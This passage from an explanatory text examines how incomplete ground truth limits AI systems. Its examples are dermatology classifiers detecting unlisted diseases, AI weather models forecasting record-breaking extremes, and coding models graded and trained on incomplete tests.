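and the other two get about 11% each. If the patient has some fourth disease, the classifier still answers "eczema, 79%". The three probabilities have to add up to 1, so nothing is left for a disease outside the list. Uber's software had the same limitation with pedestrians' goals.

Softmax also depends only on the differences between scores. Scores of −8, −10 and −10 would give the same 79%, even if such low scores meant that the photograph looked like none of the three diseases. The 79% is best read as the chance of eczema if the patient has one of the listed diseases. If a fifth of patients have something else and the scores don't help identify them, the chance of eczema is 0.79 × 0.8, or about 63%.

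Developers can lengthen the list, as Google did from 26 conditions to 419. But they may have only one or two photographs of a rare disease, too few for a classifier to learn from, and some patients will have a disease that nobody has photographed.

### Detecting unseen conditions

Roy, Ren and colleagues (2021), in *Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?*, tried to make a classifier detect diseases that were not on its list. They used 14,427 cases from the same source as Stutz and colleagues. The list included the 26 conditions with at least 100 cases each and left out 199 rarer ones, some with a single case. The 26 common conditions made up about 80% of the full collection, so in about one case in five the classifier could not name the disease.

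The simplest detector flags an image when the highest softmax probability is low. It can miss unfamiliar images because networks often give them high probabilities too, as with the 79% for eczema. It can also flag a lesion that could equally well be either of two listed diseases, since each gets about 50%, even though the classifier was trained on plenty of examples of both. A biopsy might settle which of the two it is, but a patient with an unlisted disease needs a doctor who can recognise it.

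Other detectors use the network's internal description of a new image to measure how far it lies from the training images of each listed disease. They therefore don't depend on how the network divides probability among those diseases. An image of an unlisted disease that closely resembles eczema may still lie near the eczema images.

Earlier methods had trained a network to spread its probabilities evenly over the list when given a rare disease, or had added one extra answer that meant "none of these". Roy and colleagues instead added an extra answer for each rare disease in their training data. The network learned to tell all the diseases apart and, at the same time, to separate the common group from the rare one. The probabilities of the extra answers add up to an estimate of the chance that the disease is not on the list, so the classifier doesn't have to name the rare disease correctly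 as long as it puts enough probability on the rare ones.

The researchers tested the network on rare diseases that were absent from its training data, so it could not succeed by memorizing particular ones. Their method detected these diseases better than the leading earlier methods, and combining several differently trained networks worked best. The test may have been too strict, since in practice some patients with a rare disease would have one that was in the training data. It was also too easy in one respect, because the researchers had removed cases with more than one main diagnosis. The results therefore provide little evidence about patients whose dermatologists could not agree.

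That was in 2021, and such detectors are still not standard. According to a July 2026 review, *Automated Skin Lesion and Cancer Detection Using Computer Vision*, most modern systems give a label or a probability without indicating how reliable it is. *A comprehensive study of skin lesion segmentation and classification using deep learning*, from October 2026, lists detecting unfamiliar cases and referring them to a doctor among the work still to be done.

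Detectors must also handle unfamiliar photographs of familiar diseases. Another paper from October 2026, *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI for Multi-Class Skin-Lesion Triage Under Cross-Device Domain Shift*, describes a collection of smartphone pictures that vary in lighting, resolution, background and distance. A detector could flag ordinary eczema because of a poor camera and miss a rare disease in a sharp, well-lit picture. Roy and colleagues wanted a detector to respond to differences in disease rather than in cameras, which is harder because two diseases may look only slightly different.

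General-purpose models that accept images can write the name of any disease, so they aren't limited to a fixed list. They can still mistake a rare disease for eczema.

### When to refer a patient

A detector is useful only if its warnings lead to action. The usual response is abstention, in which the classifier gives no diagnosis and passes the patient to a dermatologist. The developer has to set the threshold for abstaining. Suppose 1,000 patients use a classifier and 200 of them have an unlisted disease. For simplicity, assume it diagnoses the other 800 correctly whenever it answers.

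| Refer if the highest probability is below | Unlisted diseases missed | Needless referrals |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 120 | 40 |
| 70% | 70 | 120 |
| 90% | 20 | 360 |

Raising the threshold catches more unlisted diseases but also sends more people to a dermatologist unnecessarily. The best threshold depends on how harmful each error is. If missing a disease is twice as bad as a needless referral, the total harm is 280, 260 and 400 units for the three thresholds, so 70% is best. If it is ten times as bad, the totals are 1,240, 820 and 560, so 90% is best. Roy and colleagues also weighted errors by their likely effect on patients, because a detector that finds slightly fewer rare diseases may be safer if it finds the dangerous ones.

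The best threshold may differ between clinics, because unlisted diseases are more common in some than in others. Suppose that only 50 patients in 1,000 have an unlisted disease and that the detector works as well as before. At the 90% threshold, it now makes about 428 needless referrals to find 45 of these patients, or nearly ten for each one found. Even if a missed disease is ten times as bad as a needless referral, 70% is now the better threshold. Reducing both missed diseases and needless referrals would require a better detector.

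Referral restores some of what the labels left out, since a dermatologist can examine the patient, ask questions and take a biopsy. The dermatologist may not recognise a rare disease either, though. Referral also delays treatment and uses up appointments, so a clinic with few dermatologists may have to refer fewer patients and miss more diseases.

The same weakness can affect the detector's own ground truth. Roy and colleagues used the combined diagnoses of several dermatologists to decide whether a disease was listed or unlisted. If all of them mistook a rare disease for eczema, the case would be labelled eczema. A detector that correctly flagged it as unfamiliar would then be penalised for a needless referral.

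## AI weather models and extremes absent from the record

Some of the most destructive weather has no recorded example, whereas some doctor has usually seen a rare skin disease that is missing from a classifier's list. AI weather models learn from a few decades of past weather, so a storm stronger than any in those decades is an out-of-distribution input. Researchers disagree about how badly the models handle such events, partly because two widely used reconstructions of the same year's weather show different local records being broken.

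### Learning from a reconstructed atmosphere

Most AI weather models learn from ERA5, a reanalysis (a reconstruction of past weather) from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). Stations, balloons and satellites never measure the whole atmosphere at once, so a physics-based model fills in the rest, and ECMWF repeatedly adjusts it to fit the measurements. ERA5 has values for temperature, wind, pressure and other variables at points a quarter of a degree apart, or about 28 km at the equator.

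Training turns this history into pairs of snapshots. The input x(t) is the state of the atmosphere at one time, and the label is its state a few hours later, usually six. The model M, with adjustable settings θ, predicts

x(t + 6 hours) ≈ M(x(t), θ)

and training adjusts θ to reduce the difference from ERA5. For a ten-day forecast, the model takes 40 of these steps and uses each prediction as the input to the next.

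The ground truth is therefore partly another model's output and has that model's weaknesses. For example, *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) points out that ERA5 underestimates the peak winds of tropical cyclones. An AI model that reproduced ERA5 perfectly would make the same error, and a test on held-out ERA5 data would not reveal it.

### What a 39-year record leaves out

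Several leading models learned from the 39 years from 1979 to 2017. Suppose that a certain strength of storm has a 1% chance of striking a place in any year. The chance that the record for that place contains at least one is

1 − 0.99³⁹ ≈ 0.32

so the record probably has no example. For a once-in-1,000-years storm, the chance is only about 4%. Sampling the same years more often would not help. Four snapshots a day add up to about 57,000, but they still cover only 39 years. The Good-Turing estimate for Waymo's rare situations dealt with types of event that nobody had listed, whereas here the type is familiar and only its strongest examples are missing.

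The calculation assumes that the odds stay the same from year to year, but warming has already changed them. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that heat records over land are now broken several times more often than they would be in a stable climate.

Records from other places can fill part of the gap. Among 100 places with independent weather, about 32 would have had at least one once-in-100-years storm in 39 years. If a model can apply what it learned about one place to another, it has many more examples to use than the local record contains.

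### Training without strong cyclones

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, deliberately created a gap in the training data. A gray swan is an event that is physically possible but absent from the record. The researchers used ERA5 data from 1979 to 2015 and FourCastNet, an AI weather model from 2022 that takes relatively little computing power to train. They measured a cyclone's strength by sea-level air pressure, which is lower in stronger storms. In the tropics, a pressure below 988 hectopascals roughly indicates a storm of Category 3 or above on the five-step hurricane scale.

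They prepared five training sets and trained five copies of the model on each, starting from different random settings. They then tested all 25 models on 20 cyclones from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure in ERA5 stayed below 970 hPa for at least 12 hours, which roughly corresponds to Category 5.

| Training set | Snapshots removed | Forecasts of the strongest storms |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | none | strong, but somewhat weaker than in ERA5 |
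| Random removal | a quarter, none with a strong storm | about as good as with the complete set |
| No strong storms in the tropics | the quarter with tropical pressures below 988 hPa | pressure barely below 980 hPa |
| No strong storms in the western Pacific | those with such pressures there | well below 970 hPa for many storms there |
| No strong storms in the North Atlantic | those with such pressures there | well below 970 hPa for many storms there |

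Forecasts of Hurricane Lee, whose winds increased by 85 mph in 24 hours in 2023, show the difference. The researchers ran 255 forecasts for each training set, starting each of the five copies from 51 slightly different conditions. With the complete set and with random removal, almost all the forecasts showed the storm's pressure falling below 970 hPa, though about a day late. Without strong storms in training, every forecast kept the pressure above 980 hPa for all five days. When the researchers started these models from very strong storms, the models predicted that the storms would weaken towards the range in their training data.

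Removing the same amount of data at random did no harm, so the models failed because they lacked strong storms, not because they had fewer snapshots. Ordinary tests would have missed the problem, because the models trained without strong storms were about as accurate as the others on global weather, cyclone tracks and weak cyclones. A forecaster using one would have received a forecast of a moderate storm with no sign that anything was wrong.

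Removing strong storms from only one ocean basin harmed the forecasts much less. The models still predicted that storms in that basin would intensify, so they must have learned something from strong storms elsewhere. For three of the 13 test storms in the western Pacific, they did about as well as the models trained on everything. They did worse on the other ten, perhaps because they had fewer strong storms to learn from. The western Pacific accounts for about 51% of the snapshots removed in the tropics-wide version, and the North Atlantic for only about 9%, so removing the Pacific storms is the more demanding test.

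The training set without strong tropical storms still had plenty of storms outside the tropics with pressures below 988 hPa, but these didn't help the model with strong tropical storms. Storms outside the tropics get their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, whereas tropical cyclones get it from condensing water vapour, and wind and pressure are related differently in the two. A model seems to need examples of the same kind of storm, not just storms with the same pressure.

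The experiment was limited to one fairly old model and one kind of weather. It also removed Categories 3 and 4 along with Category 5, so the models had to extrapolate from Category 2 storms at most. Real training sets contain some Category 5 storms, and the experiment does not show whether a model trained on those could forecast a slightly stronger one. Sun and colleagues expect newer models to have the same weakness because they learn in the same way, but they call this speculation.

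### Record-breaking heat, cold and wind

In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (2026), first posted in August 2025, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues tested models on real records without changing the training data. They counted a value as a record if it was beyond anything in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017 for the same grid cell and calendar month. By this definition, 2020 had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records over land. Each record covers one grid cell at one time, so a single heatwave can account for thousands.

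The researchers compared three AI models (GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi) with HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast. Over the whole year, the AI models were generally more accurate than HRES, except for Pangu-Weather on temperature. For record-breaking weather, HRES had smaller errors than all three at almost every forecast length, and its advantage was largest for forecasts a few days ahead.

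The AI models mostly predicted temperatures that were too low for heat records and too high for cold records, and winds that were too weak. They also predicted too few records. In two-day forecasts, their errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which the weather broke the old record. Zhang and colleagues compare this to a soft cap on the predictions. A model that never predicted a temperature above the old record would be at least 1°C too low when the weather beat the record by 1°C, and at least 4°C too low when it beat it by 4°C. HRES showed this tendency much less for heat and wind, and almost not at all for cold.

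But a good model can produce the same pattern. All three AI models are deterministic, so each gives a single forecast. Training to minimise squared error makes that forecast an average of the possible outcomes. Suppose tomorrow's high is equally likely to be 38, 40, 42 or 44°C, and the old record is 41°C. The best forecast by squared error is 41°C, so the model never predicts a record even though half of such days break it. On the days that do, the average high is 43°C and the forecast is 2°C too low. On the days that break the record by at least 2°C, the high is 44°C and the forecast is 3°C too low. The error grows with the margin even though the forecast is based on the correct odds. HRES is a single physical simulation, so it does not average the extremes away.

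Because selecting events by their outcome can mislead, Zhang and colleagues also compared HRES with a version of GraphCast on cases where both had forecast a record, and HRES still did better. The result may depend on the ground truth, however. In their main comparison, they followed standard practice and judged the AI models against ERA5 but HRES against ECMWF's operational analysis, the estimate of current conditions from which HRES starts.

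Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the 2020 comparison on a coarser grid, using the same ground truth for all the models. All three AI models had smaller errors than HRES on record heat and cold when scored against ERA5, but HRES was the most accurate when scored against the operational analysis. Only the wind result held in both versions, with HRES more accurate on observed wind records. The evidence that deterministic AI models do worse on records is therefore stronger for wind than for temperature.

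The two reconstructions differ considerably in which cases count as record heat. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, compared them for 2022, using the same ERA5 thresholds for both. ERA5 had 622,799 cases of record heat and the operational analysis had 795,818, but only 317,268 cases appeared in both. About half of the ERA5 records were not records in the operational analysis, though many of these were close in place and time to cases that were.

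### Forecasts that give a range

Newer AI models are probabilistic. They produce an ensemble of forecasts covering a range of possible weather, so they don't have to average the possibilities into one forecast. Zhang and colleagues expected these models to have similar trouble forecasting record-breaking weather because they are trained on the same history, and Physics World reports that the researchers are now testing this. Two studies from October 2026 suggest the trouble is smaller than the researchers expected, at least for temperature.

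Wessel and colleagues compared two AI weather models, WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2, with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. Measured against the operational analysis, 39% to 45% of heat records exceeded every forecast in the physics-based ensemble. The share was 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11% to 21% for WeatherGen. A simple statistical correction reduced the physics-based ensemble's share to between 9% and 16%, but the corrected ensemble was still worse than both AI models at estimating the probability of a record.

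The results again depended on the choice of ground truth. When scored against ERA5, the AI models lost most of their lead and sometimes did worse than the physics-based ensemble. The researchers therefore checked the forecasts against readings from 5,778 weather stations. Both AI ensembles missed 50% to 52% of the stations' heat records entirely, compared with 62% to 63% for the physics-based one. The station readings are better evidence than either reconstruction because they do not come from a weather model.

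Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four AI ensembles on record-breaking heat, cold and wind in 2022. When the forecasts were scored against ERA5, the AI ensembles did better than the physics-based ensemble on heat and cold in almost every comparison. Results for wind were mixed, and a small version of GenCast did worse than the physics-based ensemble in every wind comparison.

A better score does not always mean that a model is better at predicting records. A common measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and what happened, counted as 1 for a record and 0 otherwise. Suppose that 5 days in 1,000 break a record. A model that gives a 10% chance every day has a total of

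995 × 0.1² + 5 × 0.9² = 14.0

and one that gives a 2% chance every day has a total of

995 × 0.02² + 5 × 0.98² ≈ 5.2

A lower score is better, so the second model wins by a wide margin, even though it gave a lower probability on the five days that mattered. Avoiding false alarms is a useful skill, but it differs from anticipating those days. On a related score that also measures how far the temperature exceeds the record, about 99% of WeatherNext 2's advantage for heat two days ahead came from cases in which no record fell. For the other three AI models the share was between 54% and 58%, so they also forecast the records themselves better.

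Forecasts of the largest records remain hard to judge because the study found only 28 cases of heat more than two standard deviations beyond the old record, and some of these belonged to the same heatwave. All the records were local. A temperature that has never occurred in London may be ordinary in Madrid, so a model can forecast a London record correctly without predicting a temperature absent from its training data.

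### Dubai's rainfall and similar storms elsewhere

In April 2024, a storm flooded Dubai. In ERA5, a 100 km square around the city averaged 60 mm of rain in 12 hours, while the highest value from 1979 to 2020 was 33 mm. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, examined how AI models had forecast the storm. They estimate that such rain falls about once in 154 years, but the 90% range runs from 38 years to about 140,000, which shows how hard it is to estimate rarity from a short record.

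Five days before the Dubai storm, GraphCast and ECMWF's AI model, AIFS, both predicted a peak of more than 50 mm of rain. Eight days ahead, GraphCast predicted over 40 mm. FuXi got the timing and place right but predicted less than 33 mm. These forecasts show that an AI model can predict rainfall far beyond the local record, though ECMWF's physics-based model also forecast the storm well.

The researchers distinguish two ways of doing this. In extrapolation, a model predicts a stronger storm's behavior from weaker storms in the same place. In translocation, it applies what it learned from equally strong or stronger storms elsewhere. Storms of the same type as Dubai's had brought as much as 126 mm of rain in 12 hours to other parts of the Northern Hemisphere during the training years. Translocation also fits the earlier cyclone experiment, in which strong storms in one ocean helped the models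 forecast those in another.

To test this, the researchers reduced any rainfall above 30 mm in 12 hours to 30 mm in similar storms outside the Dubai area, left Dubai's own history unchanged, and trained GraphCast further on the altered data. The retrained model's rainfall forecast for Dubai fell to just over 30 mm, although the model still predicted the winds and pressures correctly and was about as accurate as before on global weather.

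This is good evidence that GraphCast's forecast for Dubai depends on rainfall elsewhere, but weaker evidence that the model cannot extrapolate. The altered storms stayed in the training data with false labels, so GraphCast may have learned that storms of this kind never bring more than 30 mm. Removing the storms, as in the cyclone experiment, would have been a cleaner test, but retraining GraphCast from scratch was too expensive.

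Training examples from elsewhere do not guarantee a good forecast either. In a test on five of the wettest storms of this type from 2020 to 2023, each with at least 90 mm in 12 hours, GraphCast's five-day forecasts reached only 30 to 60 mm, although its training data contained even wetter storms. One reason is that models blur heavy rain. If a model puts a small area of heavy rain slightly in the wrong place, the error counts twice, once where the model forecast the rain and once where it fell. Spreading lighter rain over a wider area produces a smaller error. Blurring probably explains FuXi's result for Dubai as well, since its one-day forecast reached 44 mm with the same training data.

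Evidence from other rainstorms is mixed. *A historical record of four black rainstorm episodes in Hong Kong, China* (2025) reports that global AI models repeatedly predicted exceptional rain, in about the right amount, for 4 and 5 August 2025. ECMWF's physics-based model predicted a daily maximum below 100 mm near Hong Kong, which was far too low. But *MAUSAM* (2025) compared AI models with rainfall measurements from India's 2022 monsoon and found that all the models predicted too few days with more than 50 mm.

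A storm can also be rare because of its path. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that Pangu-Weather predicted cyclone tracks better than physics-based models overall, but did worse on rare tracks with a sudden turn, such as Typhoon Khanun's in 2023.

### Better labels and simulated storms

Some errors come from values that ERA5 records wrongly rather than from missing events. Chalumeau and colleagues tested AI ensembles on 178 tropical cyclones. WeatherNext 2 (research name FGN) gave better probabilities for a storm's location than ECMWF's ensemble for about 90% of the 41 storms they could compare from 2025, but its peak winds were too weak. Its developers had trained it further on the operational analysis, which has stronger winds than ERA5, yet the strength of its storms stayed closer to ERA5. This suggests that it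 kept the error from its original labels, though the researchers could not test that directly.

Better labels seem to help. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, from August 2026, presents WeatherNext Cyclones, which was trained on a database of historical cyclones as well as global analyses. For storms from 2023 to 2025, its forecasts of track, strength and size were on average as accurate as leading operational models' forecasts made at least a day later. Its inputs were much coarser than those of regional models, so low resolution had not been the main obstacle to accurate forecasts.

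Developers often give rare examples more weight in training, but this does not help with a kind of storm that has never happened, because a database of real cyclones contains no examples of it. Physics-based models can produce some. In rare-event sampling, researchers run many simulations, stop those that look ordinary and make slightly altered copies of those heading towards an extreme. *AI-boosted rare event sampling to characterize extreme weather* (2025) combines this method with a fast AI model, which can help predict which simulations are worth continuing.

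In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) start from real storms instead. They made small changes to the atmosphere at the start of a forecast of Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022. The altered storm followed a path like that of Hurricane Sandy, which struck the US East Coast in 2012, and its central pressure fell more than 20 hPa below Sandy's. They obtained similar results with four other hurricanes and suggest that such storms could serve as training data, among other uses.

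The evidence that simulated storms improve forecasts is still indirect. Zhang and colleagues point out that FourCastNet did much better on strong cyclones when its training data included some. But those storms came from ERA5, so the result doesn't show whether simulated storms would help too. Simulated storms also contain the errors of the model that produced them, and nobody can check them against observations. Sun and colleagues prefer physics-based simulations to storms from generative AI, which had not been shown to produce realistic extremes beyond its training data.

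### Physical constraints, hybrids and running both

Another proposal is to make AI models obey known physical laws. In a tropical cyclone above the lowest layer of air, the wind and the pressure pattern approximately satisfy

g ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + fV

Here r is the distance from the centre, V is the wind speed around it, Z is the height of a surface of constant pressure, g is the acceleration due to gravity and f measures the effect of the earth's rotation. The left side is the inward force from the pressure difference. The right side is the sum of the outward effects of the air's curved path and the earth's rotation.

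Sun and colleagues found that FourCastNet's cyclones broke this rule within about 200 km of the centre, whether or not its training data had included strong storms. The models trained on strong storms still forecast them fairly well, so breaking the rule cannot be the main reason why the models trained without them failed. Chalumeau and colleagues found that newer models reproduced the link between low pressure and strong wind almost as closely as the operational analysis but still made the winds too weak. Neither result suggests that physical consistency would correct the forecast strength of extreme storms, though it may be useful for other reasons.

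Hybrid forecasts combine an AI model with a physics-based one. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026) describes work by Xu and colleagues on the floods in North China in July 2023. They used Pangu-Weather to predict the large-scale weather around the region and a physics-based model for the local detail. This gave useful forecasts of 400 mm of rain up to 8.5 days ahead, compared with 3 days when the large-scale weather came from GFS, the main US physics-based model. The result comes from a single event, and a better physics-based global model might have narrowed the gap.

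Weather services can also run AI and physics-based models side by side, as Zhang and colleagues recommend. Sebastian Engelke, one of the researchers, said in a press release from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT, 2026) that physics-based models "remain indispensable" for the most extreme events. The October results weaken that claim for heat, where the AI ensembles did better. Running both is still useful, whichever is more accurate. The AI models in the 2020 comparison tended to miss the same records, possibly because they were trained on the same data, so a second AI model is a poor check on the first. A physics-based model is more likely to make different mistakes. Adding WeatherNext Cyclones to a weighted average of other models also improved that average substantially, which is direct evidence for combining forecasts.

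The best AI models also still rely on physics-based models for training data and usually for the starting conditions of each forecast, according to *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026). A weather service that saved money by letting its physics-based model deteriorate would therefore make its AI forecasts worse too.

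## Coding models trained and graded on incomplete tests

Many different programs can do the same job, so developers check code by running it rather than by comparing it with a single right answer. They write tests, small programs that run the code on chosen inputs and compare its results with the expected ones. If every test passes, the code counts as correct.

Test results are the ground truth for language models that write software. They determine a model's score on most coding benchmarks (standard sets of tasks) and often supply the reward when developers train the model further. But tests cover only some of what a program has to do. They can accept a wrong program (a false acceptance) or reject a right one because it lacks some detail that nobody asked for (a false rejection).

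### How a wrong program passes

*Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) gives a simple example of false acceptance. The task was to write a Python function that returns the items two lists have in common, sorted and without duplicates. ChatGPT's function sorted the common items and then converted them to a set, a type that drops duplicates but doesn't keep items in order. The function passed when the common items were 2 and 3, because they happened to come out in the right order, but it returned 8, 1, 6 when they were 1, 6 and 8.

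The task came from HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short Python problems that OpenAI published in 2021. It had fewer than ten tests per problem on average. The 2023 study introduced EvalPlus, a tool for adding more. A language model wrote new inputs, a program altered them to make many others, and a reference solution supplied the expected outputs. The enlarged benchmark, HumanEval+, had about 80 times as many tests.

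GPT-4's score fell from 88.4% (145 problems solved) to 76.2% (125). If the new tests were right, GPT-4 had written 39 wrong programs and the old tests had accepted 20 of them, about half. GPT-4 is now outdated, but its results show that tests can often accept wrong programs, even on short, well-defined problems.

Most of the added tests were redundant. A reduced version with 47 times fewer tests, about 16 per problem, caught nearly as many errors. As with the crop records, more data helped only where it differed from the old data in the right way.

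The researchers also found defects in 18 of HumanEval's 164 human-written reference solutions. If a reference solution is wrong, any expected output it supplies may be wrong, and adding thousands of tests only repeats the mistake.

### Tests borrowed from real projects

SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests models on real software instead of short exercises. Each task comes from one of 12 open-source Python projects and starts with an issue, a user's report of a bug or a missing feature. The model receives the issue and the project's code from before the problem was fixed, and writes a patch, a set of changes to the code. The patch must pass all the tests taken from the human fix, which the model never sees. Some fail on the old code and should pass once the problem is solved. Others pass both before and after the human fix, and check that the patch hasn't broken anything else.

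The people who wrote these tests wanted to check one particular fix, and they could also read the code and discuss it with its author. They were not trying to define every acceptable solution, so OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the tasks, with three reviewers per task. In 2024 it published the 500 that seemed sound as SWE-bench Verified.

*UTBoost* (2025) used a language model to write additional tests and found that 26 tasks in SWE-bench Verified still had insufficient tests. It also found errors in the software that reads the test results, so some grades did not match those results. Across SWE-bench Verified and a smaller set called SWE-bench Lite, the original grading had accepted 345 wrong patches. Correcting the grades affected about a quarter of the entries on the Verified leaderboard.

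OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) deals mainly with false rejection. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them:

| Flaw | Share of audited tasks |
|---|---|
| Tests require one particular implementation | 35.5% |
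| Tests check functions the issue does not mention | 18.8% |
| Other | 5.1% |

In one task, a tool for drawing diagrams of code ignored Python's type hints, which are notes on what kind of value a variable holds. The human fix added a function named `get_annotation`, and the tests imported that function by name. The name wasn't in the issue, so a patch that solved the problem without a function of that name failed before the tests ran.

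In another task, a mathematics library's function for solving equations of the form xⁿ = a (mod p) missed the solution x = 0 when a was a multiple of p. The human patch fixed this bug and two other issues, and its tests covered all three, but the task described only this bug. Models often fixed it correctly but failed the tests for the other two issues.

The 59.4% covers only tasks that OpenAI picked because a model kept failing them, so it is not an error rate for the whole benchmark. It amounts to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the 500. A model that solved every other task and none of these would score 83.6%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, which left little room to measure progress.

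Models could still pass some flawed tasks if they had seen the human fix in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One required a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue did not clearly ask for, and in its reasoning the model recalled roughly which release of the software had introduced it. OpenAI probed three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and all three could reproduce details of some tasks or their fixes. On a flawed task, a model that has memorized the fix can therefore score higher than one that solves the problem on its own.

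OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation within months. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated review with human checks flagged 200 of the 731 public tasks (27.4%) as broken, and a separate group of engineers flagged 249 (34.1%). An independent audit of the whole set, described in *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15% to 24%. The audit counted only tasks that were ambiguous or had overly narrow tests, so a lower figure is expected.

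Yet the best models' pass rate had reached 80.3%. If about 30% of tasks are broken and a model fails only about 20%, the broken tasks it passes must make up at least 10% of the benchmark. Weak tests may explain part of this. For 9.4% of tasks, the main fault human reviewers named most often was that the tests let incomplete fixes pass. The figure was 4.1% in the automated review. Memory or lucky guesses at unstated details may explain the rest.

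### Whether maintainers would accept the code

METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) compared the tests with the judgement of maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into an open-source project. METR, which evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of three projects to review 296 patches from five models released in 2024 and 2025. Of these, 265 had passed the tests. The reviewers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

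The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had accepted, and would have merged only 68% of them, so maintainers are evidently an imperfect ground truth too. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would get an adjusted score of 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would not have merged about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. On average, the models' adjusted scores were 24 percentage points lower than their test scores.

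Some of the rejected patches didn't solve the problem or broke other code, so these were ordinary false acceptances. Others worked but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. The tests were right about how those programs behaved but left out a requirement that maintainers care about, the kind of gap that the opening list called incomplete requirements.

METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. Each model had one attempt, whereas a human contributor usually revises after feedback, and better instructions might have fixed many of the style problems. The maintainers also worked without the automated checks they normally use. On the other hand, the models benefited because METR asked the maintainers to ignore missing tests and had removed stray debugging files.

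In METR's study, maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found that the tests had rejected valid work on only one issue. This result and OpenAI's audit can both be right because they measured different things. OpenAI looked for tasks whose tests could reject a correct patch, among the tasks that were hardest for o3. METR looked at particular failed patches, and a patch can be wrong even if the test is unfair. METR's sample was also small, and one issue in 27 is compatible with a true rate as high as 19%.

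Newer models do better on newer benchmarks, though no later study has repeated METR's comparison with these models. For *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) had maintainers of 36 projects write grading criteria for tasks from their own code. The maintainers marked a criterion as a blocker if they would refuse to merge a patch that failed it. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero, and other patches get a weighted score for quality. In October, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) reported scores of 45.5% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 42.8% for GPT-6 Astra on a harder set of tasks. These scores are not the percentage of patches that could be merged, because a patch can pass every blocker and still lose points for style. Cognition sells a coding agent, so it has a commercial interest in which weaknesses a benchmark measures.

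One FrontierCode task shows how hard it is to separate a real requirement from an unfair one. The model had to create a function for printing warnings and use it throughout a project. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and printed the others directly to the same place. The user would see what the maintainer wanted, but if someone later changed where the function sends warnings, only the first line of each would go to the new place. The maintainer had made this a blocker for that reason.

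A critic could call both this requirement and the name `get_annotation` unstated details, but a careful programmer could infer the requirement from the function's purpose, while nobody could have inferred the name.

### How many passing programs are wrong

The effect of false acceptance depends heavily on how often the model is right. Let s be the share of its programs that are right, a the share of wrong programs that the tests accept, and r the share of right programs that they reject. Then

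wrong share of passing programs = a(1 − s) / [a(1 − s) + (1 − r)s]

Suppose the tests accept 5% of wrong programs and never reject a right one. If a model is right 60% of the time, then of every 100 programs, 60 are right and pass, and 2 are wrong but pass, so about 3% of the passing programs are wrong. On a hard task that the model solves only 2% of the time, 4.9 wrong programs pass the same tests for every 2 right ones, so about 71% of the passing programs are wrong.

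| Share of programs that are right | a = 5%, r = 0 | a = 5%, r = 30% | a = 1%, r = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 3% | 5% | 1% |
| 20% | 17% | 22% | 4% |
| 2% | 71% | 78% | 33% |

The same thing happens when doctors screen healthy people for a rare disease and most of the positive results are false. Benchmark scores are therefore least trustworthy on the hardest tasks, which separate the best models.

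A rate of 5% may also be too low. About 50% of GPT-4's wrong programs passed the original HumanEval tests, and at that rate a quarter of the passing programs would be wrong even if the model were right 60% of the time. The rate also depends on the model. A weak model's wrong programs often crash, which any test will catch, while a better model's mistakes are more likely to involve unusual cases that the tests omit.

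### Training with a faulty checker

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts each task many times and an automatic checker gives each attempt a reward, for instance 1 if the program passes the tests and 0 if it fails. Training then makes the kinds of attempt that earned above-average rewards more likely. On the hard task above, 71% of the rewards would go to wrong programs. Whether this seriously harms training depends on which wrong programs pass.

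Suppose first that the checker accepts wrong programs at random. A right program always earns 1, and a wrong one earns 0.05 on average. The average reward over all attempts is 0.069, so right programs score far above it and wrong ones slightly below. Training therefore still favours right programs, even though most of the rewards go to wrong ones because there are so many more of them at the start.

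A simplified equation shows how this develops. Let xᵢ be the share of attempts of kind i, Rᵢ the average reward for that kind, and R̄ the average reward over all attempts. If training changes the shares in proportion to the difference,

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(Rᵢ − R̄)

then the ratio of right to wrong programs grows at the rate 1 − 0.05 = 0.95. With a perfect checker the rate would be 1. Random false acceptance therefore makes training about 5% slower but doesn't change where it ends up.

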